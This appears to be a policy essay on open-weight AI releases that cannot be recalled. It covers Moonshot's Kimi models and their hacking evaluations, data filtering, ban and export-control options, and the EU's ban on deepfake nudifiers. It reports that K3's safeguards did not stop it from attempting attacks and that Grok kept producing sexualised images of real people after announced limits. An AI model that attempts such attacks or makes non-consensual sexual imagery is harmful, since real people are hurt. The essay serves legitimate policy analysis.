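Moonshot released K3 on its own servers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly evaluated the model's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for hacking. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models managed it in about half of the 41 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

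On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Decoder, officials had explored several ways to do this since 2025: putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, or making US companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation had blocked the first attempts, but K3's release and White House staff changes revived them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China's government might also restrict exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

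Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rivals in closed models, did not sign at first but joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Anthropic replied on 27 July with a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

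Moonshot went on to publish K3's weights. In August the White House drew up a plan for voluntary vetting of advanced models before release, which exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off US access without a licence (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

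### Why nobody can take the weights back

K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and would fit on a single consumer hard drive. Developers cannot control downloaded copies of a model, and an American court order to delete them would not remove copies from private machines or from sites in countries that ignore it. The letter's signatories accept this and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

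Publishing a model's weights also makes its safety tests less informative, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards and a modified copy may comply with dangerous requests that the original refused. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

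Testing what the original model can do is more useful, but it sets only a lower limit on what later versions could do, because someone may train the model further or connect it to better tools. On Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, solved 81% three months later. Anyone who decided in July that K3 was too weak at hacking to matter had assessed only the first of many models that people could build from the same weights. Few outsiders can afford as much training as Moonshot, but the weights will still be available when training becomes cheaper.

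OpenAI accounted for some further training when it tested gpt-oss-120b for misuse, but such a test covers only the methods that the testers know and have the resources to try at the time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model stays protected when its developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on the full collection of text, and the others on versions with documents related to biological weapons filtered out.

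The full filter first searches each document for specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then examines the rest and removes those that look dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, 8% to 9% of the total.

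O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version of the test, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

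The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo safeguards that a developer added after the main training. The filtered models still resisted such tampering after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled one of the best existing safeguards. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore less likely to break the protection by accident.

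Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer to a question, the models answered well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it lacks. They point out that its user could have run the same search without it, so the model may add little in such cases. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, made the models less able to use supplied information, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

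These results may not carry over to a model like K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. A larger model might work out missing facts from the material that remains. The questions also tested factual knowledge, but making a weapon takes practical skill too. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful document in the enormous collections they use. They consider filtering more robust than other protections for open weights, but call all these techniques immature.

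### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Moonshot tried something similar with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, which the company traced to security material in two of the later stages. For the open release, Moonshot removed that material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts at every task, which was to attack a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

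| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but erased only about a sixth of its 57-point lead over K3. An attacker who can try many targets may hardly notice the difference.

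Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons. Attacking a program and repairing it take much of the same understanding of code, and Moonshot wanted its model to remain good at programming. K3.1 Pro also started from K3 and kept what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training.

Maier praises Moonshot for publishing a rare comparison of the model with and without the removal. It measures how well the released model can hack, but not how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the ability that was removed. Resistance to such fine-tuning was the main strength of the filtered biology models.

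### Who gains from open access

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' so that they can simulate attacks and find flaws first. Hosted models do not suit every defender, because a bank may be unwilling to send its private code to another company, and a hosted model's filters may block legitimate security work, as Fable 5's sometimes did. Open models can also help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, as Moonshot argues.

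Open models can also make this work much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from the same prices, so the figures support the argument only if defenders make better use of the low prices than attackers do.

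The signatories also say that open weights preserve competition and prevent a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Irreversibility can also be an advantage for users. If customers had held copies of the weights, OpenAI could not have retired GPT-4o from their machines, and the Commerce Department could not have cut off Fable 5 in an evening. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", but it also lists this dependability among the benefits of open weights.

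Several signatories profit from open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. Anthropic would face less competition without open models, as Amodei acknowledged. Both sides have commercial motives, so looking at motives is not much help in deciding who is right.

A ban could also make the risk harder to monitor. If the main hosting sites had to delete Chinese models, people could share them over file-sharing networks, where researchers would find it harder to count downloads or study modified versions. The signatories warn that early restrictions could drive development overseas. Amodei most fears a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret for its army and security services, and a ban on American companies' use of K3 would not prevent that. K3, by contrast, was public, and British and American testers published an assessment within a week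 of its release.

A rule for commercial data centres would still reach many users of a model as large as K3, so not all of the risk would move. The rule would do less against a state or a well-funded criminal group that has its own machines, and these actors could also do the most damage.

The case for keeping weights closed is strongest where attackers can act faster than defenders. A software company can write one repair and send it to all its customers. But in biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. His best-case example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would favour attackers, because even with better advice, defenders would still have to test vaccines,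 build factories and reach billions of people.

Amodei does not claim to be certain that biology works this way. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes allowing a model into the US market only after it passes such tests.

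Mandatory testing would still amount to a prohibition for some open-weight models. If testers found that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, a company hosting it could rely on filters and monitoring, but a developer that wanted to publish it would have to remove the ability from the model or keep the weights closed. Such a prohibition is narrower than a ban on all open weights, and it depends on evidence about the particular model.

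The White House plan is a poor fit for this problem because it is voluntary and exempts lower-cost open models. An exemption makes sense for weak models that students and small companies build. But testing before release matters more for an open model as capable as K3.1 Pro than for a competing hosted model.

An American law could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks the Chinese government might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

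### Small risks that add up

The marginal risk of K3.1 Pro depends on which existing tools it is compared with. On Moonshot's test, the model scores almost 48 points higher than K3 at hacking. But it scores below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so someone who could already run that model would have gained little. Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

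Comparing an open model with closed ones can make the open model look safer than it is. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal who can't get help from a hosted model may gain a lot from a weaker model that will comply. In the same tests, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

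Even with a fair comparison, a regulator who judges releases one at a time can let a large risk build up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by 0.2 percentage points over the models before it, and a regulator blocks only releases that add at least 0.5 points. The regulator would approve every release, and after ten of them the yearly chance would have risen by two points, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

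The regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, or by limiting total risk. However, a fixed baseline will eventually block models that add no further risk, because other developers will already have published equivalents that no one can withdraw. A fixed baseline works well only if the regulator can bind most of the developers who might publish.

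### How far open models lag behind

If another developer will soon publish an equivalent model, a ban on one release only delays access to its capabilities. Several groups estimated the length of such delays in 2026.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. The lag was 95 days for K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro when their weights came out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January at four months.

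Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on his measure. These tests predate the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so the current lag may be shorter.

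Open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the closed models. The delay from a ban would depend instead on how soon a different developer published an open model of the same ability. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and so 84 days behind K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had not released K3.1 Pro's weights, the public might have waited about three more months for an equivalent from an American company, or less if another Chinese developer had released one first.

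By this measure, an American ban on publishing Ergo would not have delayed the availability of an equally capable model. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, had been available since 4 November.

### What three months are worth

Suppose that defenders start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and need D months to finish. An open model with the same ability appears after L months, or after L + 3 months if a ban stops the first release. Without the ban, the public is exposed for D − L months, or not at all if the defenders finish first. The ban shortens any exposure by up to three months.

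| Time defenders need | Exposure if the open model follows after 4 months | Exposure if it follows after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None, with or without a ban | None, with or without a ban |
| 6 months | 2 months, or none with a ban | None, with or without a ban |
| 12 months | 8 months, or 5 with a ban | 5 months, or 2 with a ban |
| 36 months | 32 months, or 29 with a ban | 29 months, or 26 with a ban |

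The ban also deprives legitimate users of the model for three months. If they lose *b* a month and the harm during exposure is *h* a month, a ban that removes all three months of exposure is worthwhile when *h* is greater than *b*. If it removes only two, *h* must be more than 1.5 times *b*. If the defenders would have finished in time anyway, the ban has no benefit, and legitimate users still lose 3*b*.

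These figures assume that the defenders start work before the weights are released. If they start only at release, the public is exposed for the full D months with or without a ban, so the ban delays the harm without reducing it. Gans's argument that a pause is worth having only if people use it to learn also applies here.

A few months' warning matters most when defenders have a specific task they can finish in that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw before users receive the update, and a few months' warning could help a software company shorten that gap.

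Defences against biological weapons take years to build, so a three-month delay would not be enough time to build them. The delay could still be valuable if the possible harm is large enough. If an open model created a 1% yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people, a three-month delay would save 2,500 lives on average. But anyone who relies on this argument has to show that the model adds such a risk, since the same reasoning could justify delaying almost anything.

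A delay of months helps much less against gradual harms, such as a slow rise in online fraud, when nobody has a plan for using the time.

### Controls that work after publication

An export control can require a licence before a developer sends weights abroad, but once anyone can download them, a licence can no longer control who gets them. In June the Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic held the model and was subject to American law. Neither was true of Moonshot and K3. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.

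One such point is the supply of chips for training the next model. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) announced. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), the restrictions could push Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027 and set Moonshot back six months or more.

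If defenders need 12 months and the chip rule lengthened the lag in hacking from four months to ten, the public would be exposed for two months instead of eight. A three-month ban on one release would reduce the exposure to five months. Chip controls could therefore give defenders more time than a ban on publication, and they would also slow the development of the secret military models that worry Amodei most. But they delay useful models along with dangerous ones, companies can smuggle chips, and the controls would not affect the copies of K3.1 Pro that already exist.

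Closed developers can also make their models harder to copy through distillation, training a new model on another model's answers. Zhou describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced for this purpose in October. Like chip controls, they affect only future models.

Some controls can still limit how a published model is used. A government can forbid its own agencies to use it, as the House chairs recommended for federal contract work, or hold cloud companies liable for the models they host. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year and sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement. Such rules work on businesses that have something to lose, so they could protect an American company from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model. They would not protect it from a criminal who uses the same model to attack it, since, as Amodei put it, "bad actors are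 unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

The most dependable remaining control is to protect the systems that attackers could use a model against. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them, however many copies of the model exist.

### The last days before release

From 23 October until 4 November, K3.1 Pro was a hosted model that Moonshot could have withdrawn. The answers to the four questions differ greatly before and after Moonshot published the weights, although the model was the same.

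| Question | While only Moonshot hosted the model | After it published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How fast could someone stop it? | Moonshot could have shut it down within hours. | Hosting sites could remove the files quickly, but nobody could stop the existing copies. |
| How completely? | Every user would have lost access, unless someone had stolen the weights. | Casual users would find the model harder to get. Private copies and modified versions would keep working. |
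| At whose cost? | Moonshot would have lost revenue, and a small number of new users would have had to switch. | Law-abiding companies would have to replace the model. People who ignored the order would lose nothing. |
| What harm would remain? | Users would keep whatever the model had already given them. | People could go on misusing the surviving copies indefinitely. |

The last chance for an effective prohibition of K3.1 Pro came during those 12 days, and only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have used it. Z.AI had made better use of such an interval in August. After warning that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is too short for most defenders to prepare, but it gives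 the developer time to find a serious problem while it can still keep the weights private. Legitimate users lose very little by waiting.

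## Sexual deepfakes: a ban after the tools had spread

By the time Moonshot published Kimi K3, open image models had circulated for four years, and people had used them to make sexual images of acquaintances and public figures. On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that produce such images without the consent of the person shown. Authorities can use the ban to close a website, but not to remove a model from every private computer.

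### Open image models and the services built on them

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Tools that make them from ordinary photographs are often called nudifiers. They first became popular in 2017, according to *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026). In 2019, an early nudifier called DeepNude became widely known. Its maker withdrew it within days, but people kept sharing copies.

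In August 2022, the London company Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It could run on a home computer with a gaming graphics card. A filter blanked out sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code. They could also train the model further on pornography, or on photographs of one person, and share the result as a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the pictures the model makes.

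That November, Stability AI released version 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of the training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues later filtered out texts on biological weapons. Users complained that the new version drew people badly, and many stayed with the earlier one. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Filtering the second release could do little because people already had the unfiltered first version on their computers.

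Most customers of nudifiers never install a model, because a website runs it for them. Even children can use such a site. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes a typical offer, in which a customer signs up with an email address, uploads a portrait and gets the first few pictures free.

Large companies helped these sites find customers. In late 2025, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year. Of ten leading sites, five used services from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and six let customers log in with a Google account.

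### The Grok episode

The scandal that drew the most public attention involved a mainstream product, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and the resulting images appeared publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both are estimates of the number of images, not the number of victims. The campaign group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not establish how many images came from photographs of real people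 who had not consented.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Over the next few days, Reuters journalists tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. X blamed users for what they had asked Grok to do, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

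xAI hosted Grok and could have switched the feature off within hours. The EU may also have had the power to make it do so. In the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, the law professor Guido Noto La Diega says that authorities could already order a platform such as X to change the feature or disable it. The position of standalone apps was less clear. More than 50 EU lawmakers asked the European Commission whether existing law prohibited them, as Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps* reports. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the later ban through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a gap in the law.

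Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026 and the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The ban took effect less than a year after the Grok scandal but more than four years after the release of Stable Diffusion.

### What the new rules forbid

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Both points cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

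Point (ba) applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) applies to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant to point (bb), but the ban has an exception for activities that national law permits, for example in a criminal investigation or a test of a system's safeguards.

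A provider, meaning the company or person that supplies a system, breaks the rules in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the forbidden material.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

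A deployer, someone who uses the system under their own authority, breaks the rules only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that deployers include private individuals. However, the AI Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and the amendment did not change it. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate is therefore probably a matter for criminal law, not the AI Act.

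Point (ba) also excludes cartoonish drawings, images of invented people, and partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. It would not cover many of the bikini pictures from the Grok episode, even though those pictures helped bring about the ban.

The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules, give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider whose system is meant for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

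The rule is therefore clearer for dedicated nudifiers than for general image generators. A company such as OpenAI or Google can keep its image generator on the market by mitigating the risk, and regulators have to judge whether it has done enough. The Commission's draft guidelines on this judgement are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidance is final.

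The rule is harder to apply to open models. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. But he adds that Article 5 regulates AI systems, so it may not apply to someone who distributes only a model's weights. If it does apply, a filter like the one in the first Stable Diffusion would probably be inadequate, because users could easily disable it. A developer would be in a better position if its model could make the forbidden material only after substantial further training.

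Koever reports that anyone who removes an open model's safeguards is responsible for the modified system. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had called for this in *Addition to the AI Act*, on behalf of the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. According to the recitals, corrective measures must also be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The duty to correct misuse is therefore weakest for open releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

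The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a nudifier with a turnover of €1 million at most €70,000. For profitable small sites, the threat of closure probably matters more than the fine.

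### Nine of ten sites still online

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for the publication Indicator. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the analysis, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation also published it. News reports that credit Agora or the Greens are therefore citing the same research.

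The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. A year earlier, Indicator had counted just over 10 million worldwide visits to ten leading sites. The two lists may contain different sites, so the figures do not give an exact growth rate, but they show no sign that use was declining while lawmakers worked on the ban.

The investigators also uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture to ten sites, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main protection for people in real photographs seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking customers to confirm that they had consent.

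Austria's Green party concludes in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. The test makes this likely but does not prove it, because the picture showed nobody whose consent a site could have checked. Mantzarlis says more cautiously that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent abuse. He suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or set up a legal way to test the sites with pictures that real people have donated for the purpose.

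The check covers the first day of the ban, so it cannot show whether the ban will work. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they need time to identify a site's owner and act. Germany's Federal Network Agency has more than 40 new posts for its AI Act duties, according to Koever, but Austria had not yet named an authority, and Ireland's AI office was five months old. One of the ten sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, but nobody has established whether the ban was the reason.

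### What enforcement can still achieve

Authorities can make nudifiers harder to find and less profitable even if they cannot identify every owner. The sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google in December, and Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Greens also want Visa and Mastercard to act. A site that loses its advertising, card payments and place in search results will probably lose many casual customers, although its owner can reopen under another name.

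On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these tools. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main way to reach them. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation against online abuse, found no dedicated nudifiers in the Apple and Google stores, but Indicator reported that nudifiers often had apps there. Both could be right if some of the apps are presented as ordinary photo editors. Offlimits also found that a Google search immediately turned up pages listing nudifier websites, so removing those results could make the tools harder to find.

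Large AI companies have more to lose than the operators of obscure websites, and the Grok episode showed how many deepfakes one large company's tool can produce in a few days. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Koever notes that users can get around the blocks. The ban gives these companies a financial reason to strengthen them.

Shutting down a hosted service stops the abuse "at source", as McNamara says the EU is now doing (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), but people can also make images with a model on their own computers. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If both sites closed, other operators could still use that model. The Internet Watch Foundation's *CSA partners from around the world join forces*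 warns that nudifiers will go on harming children everywhere as long as they are legal and accessible somewhere.

A rough calculation shows how much a late ban might achieve. Suppose that websites and apps produce 90% of new images, that enforcement removes 60% of this supply, and that a third of the customers who lose their usual service find another tool. The number of new images then falls by

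0.9 × 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.36,

or 36%. That would spare many people, but it would do nothing for those whose images already exist.

### Taking down the images

Other laws deal with the images themselves. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

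Britain also has a 48-hour rule, but EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). Digital Watch reports that the British government also wants platforms to block new uploads of an image once someone has flagged it, using hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files. Internet providers would receive guidance to block foreign sites that refuse to comply.

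A takedown duty applies however someone made the image, so it covers images made with a model on a private computer, which a ban on services cannot reach. But it takes effect only after publication, and usually only after the victim has found the image, when other people may already have saved it. Laura, a British sex worker described in Tech Policy Press' *How the AI deepfake boom is outpacing Europe's safeguards*, searches the internet for fake photographs of herself, and would have to keep doing so even if every platform met its takedown deadline.

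Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The researchers could confirm a fake image online for only eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifier next to their biography or portrait. For 37 members, search engines still listed pages whose content had gone or might never have existed, and for 26 they listed pages on sites no longer online, for instance because authorities had seized them. (Some members fell into several groups.) The researchers therefore recommend that search engines automatically drop all results for a seized site.

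The four questions have very different answers for a feature, a website, a downloaded model and an image:

| Question | Grok's editing feature | Nudifier website | Downloaded model or add-on | Shared image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast could someone stop it? | xAI could have disabled it within hours, but X took about two weeks to announce firm limits. | Nine of the ten largest were still online when the ban began. | Nobody can stop the copies already on private computers. | US platforms have 48 hours from a valid request, but the victim must first find the image. |
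| How completely? | Journalists could still get sexualised images after the limits. | Authorities can close a site, but the owner may reopen elsewhere. | Hosting sites can delete the files, which mainly stops casual users. | Platforms can remove the copies they find. Private copies remain. |
| At whose cost? | xAI lost a feature, and some users lost harmless photo editing. | The owner loses income, and taxpayers pay for enforcement. | Lawful users have to find another model. | Victims search and report, and platforms process the requests. |
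| What harm remained? | People kept images they had saved. | Customers keep the images they made. | People can go on making new images. | The image may reappear at any time. |

### Could the ban have come earlier?

The harm was visible before Stable Diffusion existed, so lawmakers can't blame the delay on the Collingridge dilemma. After DeepNude in 2019, they could have banned services intended to undress people without consent, in much the same words as the EU uses now. Yet the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not include these services in its list of prohibited practices. A narrow ban would have hardly affected legitimate users if it had exempted consensual images and pictures of people who do not exist, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann recommend.

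An earlier ban on sexual deepfakes would have kept many commercial sites from growing, but it would not have stopped Stability AI from publishing a general image model. To limit what that model could produce, governments would have had to require developers, before August 2022, to remove sexual images from training data. The complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 give some idea of the drawbacks. A model trained on few images of naked bodies may be worse at drawing people in general, and artists and medical illustrators would lose a useful tool. The rule might also have offered little protection, because pornography is much easier to find than texts on biological weapons, and people could have used it to train the missing ability back into the model.

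A complete ban on open image models would have been more effective, since few people could have trained a comparable model. It would also have deprived researchers, artists and small companies of a technology with mostly lawful uses, and developers abroad might have published such models anyway. According to Koever, AlgorithmWatch warns that a milder measure, making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The case for restricting the models before release is strongest for child sexual abuse material. Developers could reduce that risk, with less harm to lawful users than a ban, by keeping either sexual images or pictures of children out of the training data, so that the model does not learn to combine them.

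The easiest improvement would have been to ban dedicated services earlier. If one in 20 of the EU's 6.3 million monthly visits produces an image of a real person without consent, and a ban eventually halves this number, the ban prevents about 160,000 images a month. Each month of delay then adds that many images that nobody can reliably delete. Lawmakers published the final text on 24 July and gave all providers until 2 December to comply. The delay made sense for companies with general image generators, which had safeguards to improve. But the EU could have banned services built to undress people without consent as soon as the regulation entered into force in July, because they had no such work to do.

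## Text and discoveries that cannot be taken back

Unlabelled AI-written text is harder to undo than a sexual deepfake. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself knows which file she wants removed, but after a while nobody can tell which texts a model wrote. Discoveries made with a model also outlast it, because nobody can make people forget them.

### How much new text AI writes

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues looked for signs of chatbot use in more than 15 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed. They used trends from before ChatGPT to predict how often each word should appear in 2024, and found that some words, such as "delves", were far more common than predicted. From this excess, they calculated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts,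 and on about 40% in some groups of papers. Both figures are minimums, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the telltale words.

Liang and colleagues used a different method in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, also from 2025. They measured word frequencies in text people wrote before ChatGPT and in text a model produced, then found the mixture of the two that best matched newer papers. They estimated that by September 2024, a model had written or substantially changed about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts, but less than 10% in mathematics. On test mixtures with known shares of model text, their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

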